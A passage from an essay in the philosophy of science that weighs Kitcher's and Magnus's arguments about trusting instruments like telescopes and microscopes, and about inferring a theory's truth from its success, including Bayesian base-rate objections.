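Kitcher's version has only the first two premises. Magnus adds the third because an empiricist may fairly ask why the burden of proof should fall on the doubter. The kitchen scale shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose a cook has tested the scale on things weighing up to five kilograms, has never looked inside, and has heard no good argument that it will behave differently with heavier things. The first two premises are true, but the scale will still be badly wrong about the sack of flour. The cook found no reason for doubt, but someone who knows nothing about springs could easily miss one.

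Kitcher thought Galileo had to make the difference between heaven and Earth look as irrelevant as the difference between London and Venice. Magnus replies that people already had positive reasons for ignoring the difference between the two cities, because they had travelled and light had behaved the same wherever they went. So the comparison does not show that we may ignore a boundary until somebody proves it matters.

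### Same instrument, same use

Magnus thinks the third premise is fairly easy to satisfy for instruments, because people use the same microscope in the same way on a penny and on a paramecium. If the same physical process produces both images, success with the penny is some reason to expect success with the paramecium.

Knowing that the instrument is the same is only part of what we need. We also need to know whether the new case differs from the old ones in a way that affects how the instrument works, and we can't infer that from the instrument being the same. A kitchen scale is the same object when someone puts a sack of flour on it, but the sack may be too heavy for it to weigh accurately.

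Galileo used his telescope somewhat differently for ships and planets. For the night sky, he covered most of the front lens because only the middle was accurately ground. Van Helden and colleagues explain that an observer who wanted a wider view by day could uncover the lens, but then had to fit a weaker eyepiece and shorten the tube. A bright point against a black sky also reveals faults in the telescope that a tower in daylight may hide. This may be why Horky noticed doubled stars, while nobody reported seeing towers doubled.

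Much of the support for the third premise therefore has to come from knowledge of what enters the instrument. Stars visible to the naked eye kept their places when viewed through the telescope, which suggested that its lenses affected starlight much as they affected any other light. In *Dioptrics* (1611), Kepler worked out geometrically how lenses affect what we see. His reasoning concerned the paths of light rays, which do not depend on whether the light came from a tower or a planet.

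Van Fraassen can accept this for the telescope, since Jupiter's moons are observable in his sense. Microscopes are a harder case, because nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at it.

### Shrinking the grid

Hacking suggests shrinking the object instead. Biologists use tiny metal grids to find their place on a specimen. The makers draw a large grid in ink with a letter at the corner of each square, reduce the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but one can hold it in tweezers, and almost any kind of microscope shows the letters as they were drawn. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the letters are there, because "we made the grid to be just that way".

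An agnostic can agree that the makers tried to produce a tiny lettered grid and still ask whether they succeeded, which is what the microscope is supposed to show. Hacking adds that we know the manufacturing process is reliable because we can check its results with the microscope. This makes his argument circular, at least in this form.

Magnus proposes a series of grids, from one that is easy to see to one that is invisible to everyone. Suppose the letters on the first grid are 6.4 millimetres high and each copy is half the size of the one before, giving heights of 3.2, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 millimetres. At ordinary reading distance, a person with normal sight can just about read the 0.4-millimetre letters, someone with exceptionally sharp sight may manage the 0.2-millimetre ones, and nobody can read the last set. People can check both the copying and the microscope by eye down to the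 smallest letters that someone can read.

Someone then puts the last grid under the microscope and sees the right letters in the right squares. If the copying had failed, the microscope would have had to produce the letters itself, and if only the microscope had failed, the letters should have looked garbled. The agnostic has to suppose that both failed at the same step and that their errors cancelled out, though the only reason to expect trouble at 0.1 millimetres is that human eyesight reaches its limit there. This seems to me a strong case for the optical microscope, much stronger than the observation that it is the same piece of glass.

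### Where size does matter

The strategy could still have misled a biologist in 1800. Microscopes of that time magnified, but their lenses focused different colours at different points and blurred fine detail. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, banned them from his laboratory, and Hacking thinks he was right to. As late as the 1860s, biologists seriously debated whether globules produced by their microscopes were really present in living material.

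Better lenses removed most of these faults, but in 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe found a more fundamental difference between large and small objects. When light passes through a row of evenly spaced slits, some goes straight on and some bends. If the slits are a distance d apart and the light has wavelength λ, the first bent ray leaves at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/d. Abbe realised that a microscope can show the slits as separate only if its lens collects this ray as well as the straight one.

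When green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) passes through slits 1,000 nanometres apart, the first ray bends by 30 degrees, and a good lens can collect it. With slits 600 nanometres apart, the angle is about 56 degrees, and the ray is harder to collect. With slits less than 500 nanometres apart, there is no bent ray, and the slits merge into an even glow. Slanting the light and putting oil between the specimen and the lens lowers the limit to roughly 200 nanometres. According to Asimov Press' *Making the Electron Microscope*, biologists knew by the late nineteenth century that they were approaching such a limit.

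A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded from Abbe's work that there was "no comparison between microscopic and macroscopic vision". Abbe's theory gives a reason to think that small things are different, which seems to threaten the second premise, but it doesn't support a boundary at the limit of eyesight. The difference becomes serious at around a thousandth of a millimetre. Reviewed's *Photography of the Unseen Part 1* estimates that the smallest thing a person can see is about a tenth of a millimetre wide, which is a hundred times larger. The theory puts the boundary at the smaller size and explains what goes wrong there, as someone who understood springs could do for the kitchen scale.

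### Instruments that work by different physics

Biologists use electron microscopes, which form images with beams of electrons instead of light, to see details smaller than 200 nanometres. A low-power electron microscope shows about as much detail as a high-power optical one, so people can compare images of the same object from both.

Hacking describes such a comparison from his first experience in a laboratory. Electron micrographs of blood platelets showed small dots, known as dense bodies, which might have been real or produced by the microscope. Researchers mounted slices of platelet on a lettered grid, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen gives off. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same places.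 Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were spurious, but he changed his mind within five minutes of examining the finished pictures.

The two microscopes have almost no physics in common, so Hacking thinks it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. For a rough estimate of the odds, suppose a picture is divided into 100 equal cells, five of which contain dots. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five cells out of 100, so if the second microscope scattered five false dots at random, it would match the first about once in 75 million tries.

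That figure depends on the two microscopes' errors being unrelated. Telescopes of the same design all blurred Saturn's ring, so agreement among more of them would not have helped. The platelet pictures are much better evidence, but both microscopes viewed the same specimen. If slicing or mounting the platelet had created the dots, both would have recorded them. The comparison rules out the electron microscope as the source of the dots, but damage to the specimen needs a separate check, such as preparing it in a different way.

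Hacking also stresses that biologists manipulate the cells they observe. They push a fine glass needle through a cell wall under the microscope, turn a large screw by hand, and watch fluid come out of the needle's tip inside the cell. It would be odd for the image to change when and where they expect if it had no connection with a real cell. He thinks such practical skills support confidence in what microscopes show more than optical theory does, because biologists trusted much of what they saw long before Abbe corrected the accepted theory of the microscope.

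This helps with the third premise. An empiricist may object that a theory of lenses or electrons has been confirmed only for observable things, so relying on it here assumes what we want to show. An argument from agreement between unrelated instruments relies less on theory, but we still have to know enough about how the instruments work to judge that they are unlikely to share an error.

### Where van Fraassen would stop

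Van Fraassen doesn't much mind conceding the case of the optical microscope, because such microscopes "don't reveal all that much of the cosmos". He writes that he will be happy if people remain agnostic about what the electron microscope seems to show. His view would lose its point only if no line between the observable and the unobservable mattered to our understanding of science.

Magnus doubts that van Fraassen can accept what optical microscopes show and stop there. Once we believe what they show, we can use them to check electron microscopes, just as we used our eyes to check optical ones. The two kinds of microscope agree wherever their ranges overlap, and we know of no general reason why electron microscopes should become unreliable just beyond the range of optical ones. The argument for trusting optical microscopes therefore extends to electron microscopes, and to any later instrument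 whose range overlaps with that of an earlier one. Van Fraassen can still refuse to believe what optical microscopes show, but if he does believe it, he needs a reason for stopping that applies to electron microscopes in particular.

Feser (2026) reads van Fraassen as conceding a more basic point, that microscope images belong with reflections, which are images of real things, rather than with rainbows. But in his 2001 paper, van Fraassen leaves open which group they belong to.

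### Do errors accumulate?

There are reasons to be more cautious about electron microscopes. A Caltech textbook explains that the electrons damage the specimen and that the instrument needs a vacuum, in which the water in a cell instantly boils away. Researchers can dry the specimen first, but this changes its structure, and they often coat it with metal. An optical microscope can reveal such damage only if it is larger than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes show details a hundred times smaller, so much of what they show is far too small to check with an optical microscope.

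We should also be less sure of a long chain of instruments than of any single step in it. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each step from the eye to the magnifying glass, then to the optical microscope, and then to the electron microscope. If the chances of error are independent, we should be only about 86 per cent sure that all three steps are sound (0.95³ ≈ 0.857), and about 60 per cent sure of ten such steps. An empiricist could fairly use this to argue that belief should weaken as the chain gets longer, but the decline would be gradual, with no sudden drop at the limit of eyesight.

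But scientists seldom rely on a single chain. They can put Hacking's grids under an electron microscope directly, test a specimen's chemistry, or look at it with an acoustic microscope, which uses sound. If two routes to the same conclusion each have an 86 per cent chance of being sound and share no source of error, the chance that both are unsound is about 2 per cent (0.143² ≈ 0.020). But if every route uses the same preparation, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it ruined the specimen, adding more microscopes will not reduce that 5 per cent.

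Errors therefore build up mainly when each instrument is checked only against the previous one. This gives van Fraassen good reason to doubt particular details in electron micrographs, especially tiny ones that only one technique has shown, but not to be agnostic about everything that electron microscopes show. The dense bodies are a clear case where agnosticism looks hard to defend.

### Finding a thing and knowing what it is

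The researchers who confirmed that the dense bodies existed did not know what these bodies were. They guessed from how the bodies moved and changed that they might matter to the biology of blood, but Hacking says microscopy could never settle this without help from biochemistry. He also recalls that *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense then, because nobody understood what a gene was.

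Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts that Kitcher's strategy commits us to the existence of unobservable things, but denies that it shows our representations of them to be even approximately accurate. Galileo's observations of Saturn fit this view well, since he was right that something was there but wrong about its shape. The lettered grids fit it less well, because the microscope also shows the letters' shapes correctly, and people can test this at every size down to the limit of their eyesight. How much an instrument entitles us to believe depends on what people have tested it for. Tests on letters support beliefs about shape and position, but not about what a dense body does in a platelet, which anyone who wants to know the mechanism must also find out.

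## From a theory's success to its truth

Scientists usually need a theory to find out what a hidden thing such as a dense body does, and their main reason for believing the theory is that it works. Some realists defend this step from success to truth by asking what else could explain the success, while Kitcher defends it by asking how often success and truth have gone together in cases where people could check.

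### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam's *What Is "Realism"?* (1975) describes the usual realist argument. Physicists use theories about electrons and curved space-time, and biologists use a theory about DNA, to make predictions about observable things, and the predictions come true. On this argument, we should expect that success if electrons, curved space-time and DNA exist and behave roughly as the theories imply, but it looks like a miracle if they don't exist. Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* quotes Putnam's best-known version, in which every philosophy except realism leaves scientific success looking miraculous.

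Putnam adds an argument from the philosopher Richard Boyd. A new theory has to reproduce the old one's correct predictions, but it could do so without preserving the old theory's laws. Physicists usually try to preserve them anyway, at least as approximations, although this is often the hardest way to build a new theory. Relativity, for example, multiplies Newton's formula for momentum by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, which circles the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, this factor exceeds 1 by only five parts in a billion. Boyd thinks preserving the old laws works because they were approximately true.

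One of Putnam's examples is the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for an unseen planet. The same policy led them to look for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but there was none. An empiricist can add that Neptune is observable, so finding it shows only that Newton's law was a good guide to observable things.

Musgrave presents the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation, which in outline runs:

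1. When one explanation of a fact is better than all the others we have, it is reasonable to believe it.
2. All of a certain theory's predictions about observable things are correct.
3. The best available explanation of this is that the theory is true.
4. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true.

People reason like this all the time. In van Fraassen's example, someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, notices that cheese keeps disappearing, and concludes that there is a mouse. The conclusion might be false, but Musgrave's first line allows for that, because a belief can be reasonable and still be wrong.

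An empiricist might accept the first line and conclude only that the theory is empirically adequate. Musgrave replies that a theory's empirical adequacy is not an explanation. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it were raining" does not. Anyone who believes the best explanation therefore has to believe the theory itself.

This reply works only against people who accept its first premise, and van Fraassen doesn't. Musgrave also concedes that no evidence could favour a theory over the claim that it is empirically adequate, because the two agree about everything observable. He accepts that a theory can explain more without having more evidence in its favour. Van Fraassen can then agree that truth would be the better explanation, and ask why that is a reason to believe the theory.

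The second line is also very demanding, since few theories have been right about everything observable. Musgrave explains partial success by partial truth. "All swans are white" is false, since Australia has black swans, but it serves European birdwatchers well because all European swans are white. Realists need some account of this kind, since theories that posited an ether or a fluid of heat were successful too.

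### Only the successful survive

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen argued that we can explain the success of science without calling it a miracle or assuming that its theories are true. He compared theories to mice that run from cats. Mice that failed to run died out, so the surviving mice run, and we need not suppose that they do so because they correctly understand that the cat is their enemy. Likewise, scientists discard theories that predict badly, so those that remain predict well.

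Selection can explain why the surviving theories have good records, but it gives no reason to expect them to go on succeeding, as our best theories do. Suppose 1,024 theories each predict the results of ten yes-or-no experiments no better than chance. On average, one of them will get all ten right (1,024 × 0.5¹⁰ = 1). If scientists discard the rest, the remaining theory will have a perfect record by luck, and its chance of getting the next ten experiments right will again be only 1 in 1,024.

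The philosopher Peter Lipton illustrated a related point with a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does, which depends on that person's genes. Similarly, the fact that scientists keep only successful theories does not explain why a particular theory succeeds.

Van Fraassen can answer that the surviving theories have captured real regularities in nature. This would explain why they continue to succeed, but Musgrave would call the explanation circular, since a theory that captures all the observable regularities is simply one whose predictions about observables are true. The club example also raises a difficulty for realists. Some members may have inherited their red hair and others may dye it. Similarly, even if each theory's success needs an explanation, the explanation need not be the same for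 every theory.

Lipton also raised a problem for the realist's explanation, and Magnus uses it. When scientists infer an explanation, they usually infer a cause, such as the mouse that makes the scratching and eats the cheese, whereas the truth of the sentence "There is a mouse" causes neither. A true theory has true consequences as a matter of logic, and Lipton says that its truth "does not cause" them. So even if scientists are good at inferring causes, their record does not support inferring that a theory is true, because truth is a different kind of explanation.

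A realist can avoid this objection by leaving truth out of the argument. Physicists can infer that electrons cause the tracks in a cloud chamber, just as the householder infers that a mouse causes the scratching. If the inference is sound, the claim that electrons exist is true, and the realist doesn't have to say that its truth caused anything. But realists then have to defend each inference to an unobservable cause separately, instead of relying on a single argument from the success of science as a whole.

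### Kitcher's inquirer

In *Real Realism*, Kitcher instead starts from our everyday ways of finding things out. As Magnus describes the argument, an inquirer has theories about things that are temporarily hidden from her. Later she looks for herself, or asks someone who has looked, and finds that the successful theories were generally true. Kitcher then extends this correlation between success and truth to theories about things that nobody will ever see.

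A plumber has to put up shelves on a wall with pipes behind it. She listens for running water, feels for warm patches, and sketches where the pipes must run. Using the sketch, she drills forty holes without causing a leak, some within a centimetre of a pipe. Years later, builders strip off the plaster and find the pipes where she drew them. After this has happened with many walls, she has good reason to trust a sketch that has guided her drilling equally well on a wall that nobody will open. Kitcher thinks we have the same kind of reason to trust a theory about molecules that has guided chemists equally well.

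Here we check the inference from success to truth and then extend it, as Galileo's contemporaries did with the telescope. The argument does not depend on inference to the best explanation, and Lipton's objection does not affect it. The plumber only has to believe that truth and success go together, not that truth causes success.

Egg, in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, reconstructs the argument a little differently. When we watch other people deal with their surroundings, we assume that we could not explain their success unless some of their representations, such as beliefs and maps, were accurate. Kitcher extends this link between accuracy and success to the unobservable things of advanced science. He also holds that whether a representation is accurate does not depend on anyone observing what it represents. This version brings explanation back into the argument,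 but that does little harm in everyday cases, because an onlooker can compare the map with the streets.

### The map-reader

Kitcher gives an example of such an onlooker in *Pragmatism and Realism*. He adapts it from William James, who wrote that a person can know what "Memorial Hall" refers to by being able to lead someone there. A woman first leads us to Memorial Hall, so we know which building she means. Then we take her to a part of the neighbourhood she doesn't know, give her a map, and ask her to find her way back while thinking aloud. We hear her match a symbol to a church and a line to a street, and watch her turn where the map shows a turning. If the map is good and she reads it well, she finds her way back.

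When we watch someone find her way with a map, we can see both the map and the streets, so we can tell that she succeeds partly because they correspond. Kitcher then asks us to imagine other people watching us in the same way. They would likewise explain our successes by the match between our representations and the world. He applies this reasoning to a geneticist who uses maps of genes to alter bacteria and flies.

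Unlike the map-reader, the geneticist cannot compare the map with what it represents using unaided eyes. Suppose breeding experiments show that genes A and B become separated in 5 per cent of a fly's offspring, and genes B and C in 3 per cent. The geneticist draws the three in a line, with B in the middle. If separations in the two stretches happen independently, A and C should become separated in about 7.7 per cent of offspring. (The sum is 8 per cent, but when both stretches separate, which happens in 0.15 per cent of cases, A and C end up together again, so we subtract twice that.) The geneticist counts flies and finds 7.7 per cent. The map's prediction is correct, but since only the flies can be seen with unaided eyes, a constructive empiricist can treat the map as an excellent summary of what happens when people breed flies.

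Kitcher counts only some successes as evidence of truth. He calls success "world-adjusting" when a representation lets people intervene systematically and reach goals they could not reach before, such as getting bacteria to produce ingredients for drugs. "Cultural" success is wide transmission, which tunes, recipes and fashions in dress can also have. Nobody would infer truth from cultural success, since millions of people can be wrong. The distinction also matters for van Fraassen's comparison with mice, because if scientists kept theories for being fashionable or easy to teach, selection would not even explain why the surviving theories predict well.

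### Four restrictions on success

World-adjusting success can still come from false beliefs. Magnus lists four restrictions that Kitcher places on the kind of success from which we may infer truth. Each rules out a way a false belief can be useful.

Only success at prediction and at guiding interventions counts when arguing from a theory's success to its truth. Magnus imagines a smoker who wants to quit. "Smoking is bad for me" may help, but so may "Evil aliens will smite me if I light up again". The belief about aliens succeeds as a motive but not as a prediction, because as long as the smoker doesn't light up, nobody finds out what would happen if they did.

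The theory must also succeed over a wide domain and allow people to make fine distinctions. The first requirement excludes the European birdwatcher's belief that all swans are white, which works only in a limited area. The second excludes a fortune-teller's prediction that every client will see a change, because almost anything that happens will fit it.

Success supports a theory's truth only if the task does not tolerate error. Suppose a walker with a wildly inaccurate map of a valley wants to reach the river at the bottom. Every downhill path leads there, so she would succeed with almost any map. A plumber's task tolerates much less error, because a mistake of a centimetre could flood the kitchen.

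Finally, the success must not depend on errors that cancel out. Suppose a walker thinks that one centimetre on her map stands for 100 metres and that her stride is one metre long, when the true figures are 80 metres and 80 centimetres. To reach a farm ten centimetres away on the map, she takes 1,000 steps. These cover 800 metres, which is the actual distance, so she arrives. In a shorter example from Musgrave, the false premises "Dogs are two-legged" and "Humans are dogs" entail the true conclusion that humans are two-legged.

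The last restriction is hard to apply to things we cannot see. We know that the walker made two errors because we can measure her stride and the distance to the farm. Without such measurements, the best test is to change one part of the calculation and keep the rest. If she instead cycles 1,000 metres by an accurate distance meter, she will overshoot the farm by 200 metres. Scientists can similarly use the same assumption in many different calculations, where other errors are unlikely to cancel an error in that assumption every time. But realists cannot dismiss every successful false theory as a case of cancelling errors, because that would make success a sign of truth by definition.

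Magnus grants that realists could add more restrictions if further counterexamples turned up. But each restriction leaves fewer theories that count as successful, and fewer checked cases from which to learn the correlation. Vickers (2019) describes a similar trade-off in the wider debate. Realists have made the inference from success to truth more local and more qualified, which Vickers thinks gives them a chance of answering the objections from history but exposes them to more objections of other kinds.

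### Do successful theories form one class?

Magnus thinks we have no positive reason to extend even the restricted inference beyond what we can check. A microscope stays the same from one use to the next, but two successful theories may have nothing material in common. He asks why we should suppose that successful theories "form a unified class of phenomena". If they do not, the plumber's record with pipes may be no evidence about whether a physicist's theory of electrons is true.

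The comparison with instruments may overstate this point, since the kitchen scale that failed with a sack of flour was still the same scale. We need to know why success went with truth in the cases we checked, and whether the same reason applies in the new case. The plumber's successful sketches were true because a wrong sketch would probably have led her to drill into a pipe. Perhaps a wrong theory of electrons would also have led physicists into mistakes by now.

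A more specific problem is that the checked cases cannot show whether Kitcher's rule is better than a more cautious one, which tells us to infer from a theory's success only that it is empirically adequate. A sketch of pipes is entirely about observable things, so it is empirically adequate if and only if it is true. The two rules therefore did equally well every time builders opened a wall. They give different advice only about unobservables.

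Kitcher could reply that any record leaves this sort of choice open. The plumber's record also fits the rule that successful sketches are accurate only for walls that builders will one day open. She rightly ignores that rule because she knows of no way future building work could affect whether her sketch is right. The cautious rule is harder to ignore, because a theory about unobservables can be false even if it is right about everything observable. This can't happen with a sketch of pipes, since pipes are observable, so the plumber's record could not have shown how often it happens with theories about unobservables.

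Instruments can supply some of the missing cases. Once we have reason to trust an instrument, we can use it to check theories about things too small to see, as the Braggs did with X-rays for van 't Hoff's tetrahedron. This helps us test whether successful theories still tend to be true when they describe things we can't see. But the argument from success then depends on the argument for instruments, and instruments don't help with theories about things they can't show separately. Magnus similarly thinks the Galilean strategy should lead us to believe in many things that empiricists would rather leave open, but not through a general inference from success to truth.

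### Who has to prove what

Kitcher thinks this asks too much of the realist. In a passage Magnus quotes, Kitcher denies that empiricists "can simply stipulate the limits of reliability of this correlation". He thinks we should set those limits by our best overall views about how the world works. Magnus answers that the empiricist is not stipulating anything, and that the realist, who wants to extend the correlation, should give a reason for doing so. Appealing to our overall views will not settle the matter either, because realists and empiricists have different ones.

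Magnus has the stronger argument where van Fraassen is concerned. Van Fraassen claims only that we may remain agnostic, so a realist who thinks agnosticism is a mistake has to show why. Kitcher's complaint would be fair against someone who told chemists to stop believing in molecules. That person would also need a reason, and pointing out that the chemists had checked their inference only on visible things would be a weak one if they had other evidence.

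The history of the neutrino shows what such evidence can look like. Egg recounts that Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle in 1930 because energy seemed to disappear in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. Pauli called the idea "a desperate way out". Enrico Fermi then built a very successful theory of beta decay on it. Even so, the physicist Crane wrote in 1948 that not everyone would say they believed in the neutrino, although almost everyone used it when thinking about beta decay. Physicists who used the neutrino without saying they believed in it were treating it much as a constructive empiricist would.

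A neutrino that strikes a proton can produce a neutron and a positron (the electron's positively charged counterpart), which set off two distinct pulses in a detector. In the 1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan looked for such pairs of pulses and found them. They then investigated whether anything other than a positron could have caused the first pulse, or anything other than a neutron the second. By 1956 they had concluded that neutrinos caused at least some of the pairs.

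Egg argues that we should believe in posits to which we can ascribe a concrete causal role of this kind, and be more doubtful about those that appear only in successful theoretical hypotheses. This fits Magnus's suspicion that successful theories do not form one class. Fermi's success gave physicists a reason to use the neutrino hypothesis, and Reines and Cowan gave them a further reason to believe it. But their argument depended on already accepting neutrons and positrons. Egg suggests we could justify those the same way, working back step by step to more familiar things, but he only sketches how.

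In *a link and some whinging about realism* (2016), Magnus describes his position as a middle ground. He is more confident in the existence of electrons than in some poorly confirmed observable phenomena, but he does not believe in superstrings, the tiny vibrating strings of a speculative theory in physics. He thinks that evidence often justifies belief in more than the observable parts of a theory, but that how much more may vary from case to case, perhaps with no general rule. This is less satisfying than a general inference from success to truth, but it fits the case of the neutrino better. Fermi's theory could be called successful in both 1948 and 1956, but the evidence for neutrinos was much stronger by 1956.

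### Does the argument need correspondence?

If truth were just success, a theory's success would trivially imply its truth. James is often read as equating the two, because he described the true as what is expedient in our thinking. Kitcher thinks this reading is unfair to James, and that the view itself is hopeless because it would make comforting falsehoods true. He prefers a correspondence theory, on which a sentence is true when its words refer to things in the world and those things are as the sentence describes them.

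His version of correspondence is modest because it doesn't require a single correct way of dividing the world into things. Geologists, keen walkers and water-sports enthusiasts might draw the boundary of Manhattan in different places and so give different figures for its area. They could all be right, because each group uses "Manhattan" for a slightly different piece of the world. But correspondence still rules out some theories. There is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought all burning things gave off, however we draw the boundaries.

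Deflationists about truth think that even this is more than we need. In their view, to call the sentence "The brook is past the willows" true is just to say that the brook is past the willows. Kitcher argues that they cannot explain systematic success. Wrenn's *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* discusses Kitcher's example of Ophelia, who relies on a map of Elsinore and almost never gets lost. Kitcher explains why the routes she chooses work by appealing to causal relations between the symbols in her mind and the places around her.

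Wrenn replies that these causal relations do not explain her success. Suppose Ophelia has memorised the map, and lightning destroys the part of her brain that stores it but by chance leaves an exact copy in its place. The copy has no history connecting it to Elsinore, yet she finds the brook as easily as before. If instead someone secretly rearranges Elsinore overnight, her memory keeps its old causal connections, but she gets lost. Her success depends on things being where she thinks they are, and a deflationist can say that too.

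Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, argues that a deflationist can use the Galilean strategy twice, first to argue that successful theories about unobservables are true, and then to argue that the things in those theories exist independently of us. Kitcher gets both conclusions at once because he builds independence into his notion of truth, but a realist can argue for them separately. One can also restate Kitcher's argument without the word "representation", as a claim that successful beliefs about observable things are usually true and that the same holds for unobservable ones. This version works with any account of truth that both sides accept, and it faces the same objection from Magnus as the original.

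Suárez argues that Kitcher's argument is either unsound or invalid, depending on what "representation" means. The dilemma could arise as follows. If an accurate representation has to match its object, everyday success may not require one, since people sometimes succeed with crude rules of thumb. If it only has to be a good guide to action, everyday success does require one, but it doesn't follow that successful theories match the world. Suárez therefore concludes only that unobservable things exist, a position he calls the bare view.

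The bare view may have too little content to be useful. Musgrave imagines telling someone that he believes in hobgoblins but does not believe anything else about them, such as that they are little people who creep into houses at night. He would then believe almost nothing, and the belief could not explain anything. Reines and Cowan had evidence for more than the neutrino's existence, because their pulses showed that it could strike a proton and produce a neutron and a positron. Egg reports that when he presented this case at a workshop, a commentator objected that knowing what a thing does without knowing what it is no longer counts as realism. But much of understanding a mechanism is knowing what its parts do.

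## How far a success should raise confidence

Physicists had stronger evidence for neutrinos in 1956 than in 1948, but that leaves open how confident they should have been at either date. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a success should raise our confidence in a theory, and shows what else we need to know first. The main tool is a rule named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister:

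P(T|S) = P(S|T)P(T) / [P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)P(not-T)]

Here T is the claim that a theory is true, or near enough, and S is the claim that it succeeds, for example by passing a certain test. P(T) is the prior probability, which is the probability we give T before we learn the result, and P(not-T) is 1 − P(T). P(S|T) is the probability that the theory succeeds given that it is true, and P(S|not-T) is the probability that it succeeds given that it is false. We want to know P(T|S), the probability that the theory is true given that it succeeded.

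Suppose scientists have proposed 10,000 theories, of which 1 in 100 is true. True theories pass a test 95 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent of the time. Then 95 of the 100 true theories pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 successful theories, about 16 per cent, are true. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer: 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16. If half the theories had been true to begin with, 4,750 true ones and 250 false ones would have passed the same test, and a successful theory would have had a 95 per cent chance of being true.

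### A second success

Several successes are easier to follow using odds. A theory with a 1 in 100 chance of being true has odds of 1 to 99. A success multiplies the first number by P(S|T)/P(S|not-T), which is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The new odds are 19 to 99, or 16 per cent, as before. A second success multiplies the first number by 19 again, giving 361 to 99, or about 78 per cent, and a third raises the probability to almost 99 per cent.

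This assumes that the successes are conditionally independent, meaning that among true theories, passing the first test makes no difference to the chance of passing the second, and likewise among false theories. That assumption often fails. For example, the simplest theory of gases treats molecules as having no size. This is false, but the error hardly matters at ordinary pressures, so if the theory passes a test on nitrogen at ordinary pressure, it will probably pass one on oxygen too. Suppose that half of the false theories that pass the first test also pass the second. The second success then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the probability rises from 16 to 27 per cent instead of 78. We would learn more from a test at very high pressure, where the size of the molecules matters.

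### The missing base rate

The no-miracles argument relies on the claims that a true theory would probably succeed, so P(S|T) is high, and that a false one probably would not, so P(S|not-T) is low. But the probability that a successful theory is true also depends on P(T), the proportion of true theories among all the candidates. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson accused realists of ignoring this base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

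Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate the mistake with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will have the disease. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, but many people would say 95 per cent. Psychologists have found that even doctors make this mistake.

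Magnus and Callender then present realists with a dilemma. If we can estimate what proportion of our current theories are true, we must have some independent way of telling that a theory is true, and we don't need the no-miracles argument. If we can't, realists who use the argument have to assume that a fair number are true, which is what antirealists doubt.

The first half of the dilemma seems too quick. A doctor who knows how common a disease is still learns something from a positive test. Likewise, if we knew that 1 in 100 candidate theories was true, a success would raise a theory's probability of being true from 1 to 16 per cent. The second half is harder to answer. Doctors can learn how common a disease is by waiting for symptoms to appear, but a true theory about unobservables never gives any further sign that it is true.

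The objection doesn't affect every argument for hidden things. When physicists recorded events that looked like traces of the W particle, they needed to know how often other processes would produce the same pattern. They could estimate this from separately tested theories about other particles. Magnus and Callender therefore accept "retail" arguments, about particular things such as atoms, and reject "wholesale" ones about all or most of mature science.

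Stathis Psillos, a leading realist, argued that we may ignore a low base rate of true theories because only a theory's truth explains its success. Dyck (2023) replies in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* that having a disease explains a positive test and being healthy does not, yet no epidemiologist would ignore how rare the disease is. *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (Howson 2013) also rejects Psillos's attempt to save the no-miracles argument.

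Another reply is to consider a narrower group of theories. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) points out that realists defend only well-established theories, not all current ones. True theories may well be more common in that group. But scientists usually regard a theory as well established partly because it has succeeded, so most false theories in the group will also be successful, and success will not help us tell the true theories from the false ones.

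### Counting a field's successes

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge wrongly treats theories as if they were picked at random. In Henderson's view, the high success rate of science is evidence that scientists' methods favour approximately true theories. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports the objection that this still puts no lower limit on the base rate. If only one theory in a million were true, methods that made true theories ten times as common would raise their share to only one in 100,000.

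Dawid and Hartmann's reply, which Nyström defends, does set a lower limit. They propose looking at how often theories in a whole field succeed. Suppose scientists have tested 100 theories and 20 succeeded. If false theories succeed only 5 per cent of the time, we should expect no more than five successful false theories, so about 15 or more of the 20 should be true. In symbols, the overall success rate is P(S) = P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)P(not-T), which we can rearrange as:

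P(T) = [P(S) − P(S|not-T)] / [P(S|T) − P(S|not-T)]

If true theories succeed 95 per cent of the time, P(T) is 0.15/0.90, or about 17 per cent, and a success raises it to 79 per cent. More generally, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false if the field's success rate is more than twice P(S|not-T). In the example with 10,000 theories, only 5.9 per cent succeeded, slightly more than the 5 per cent we would expect if all of them were false.

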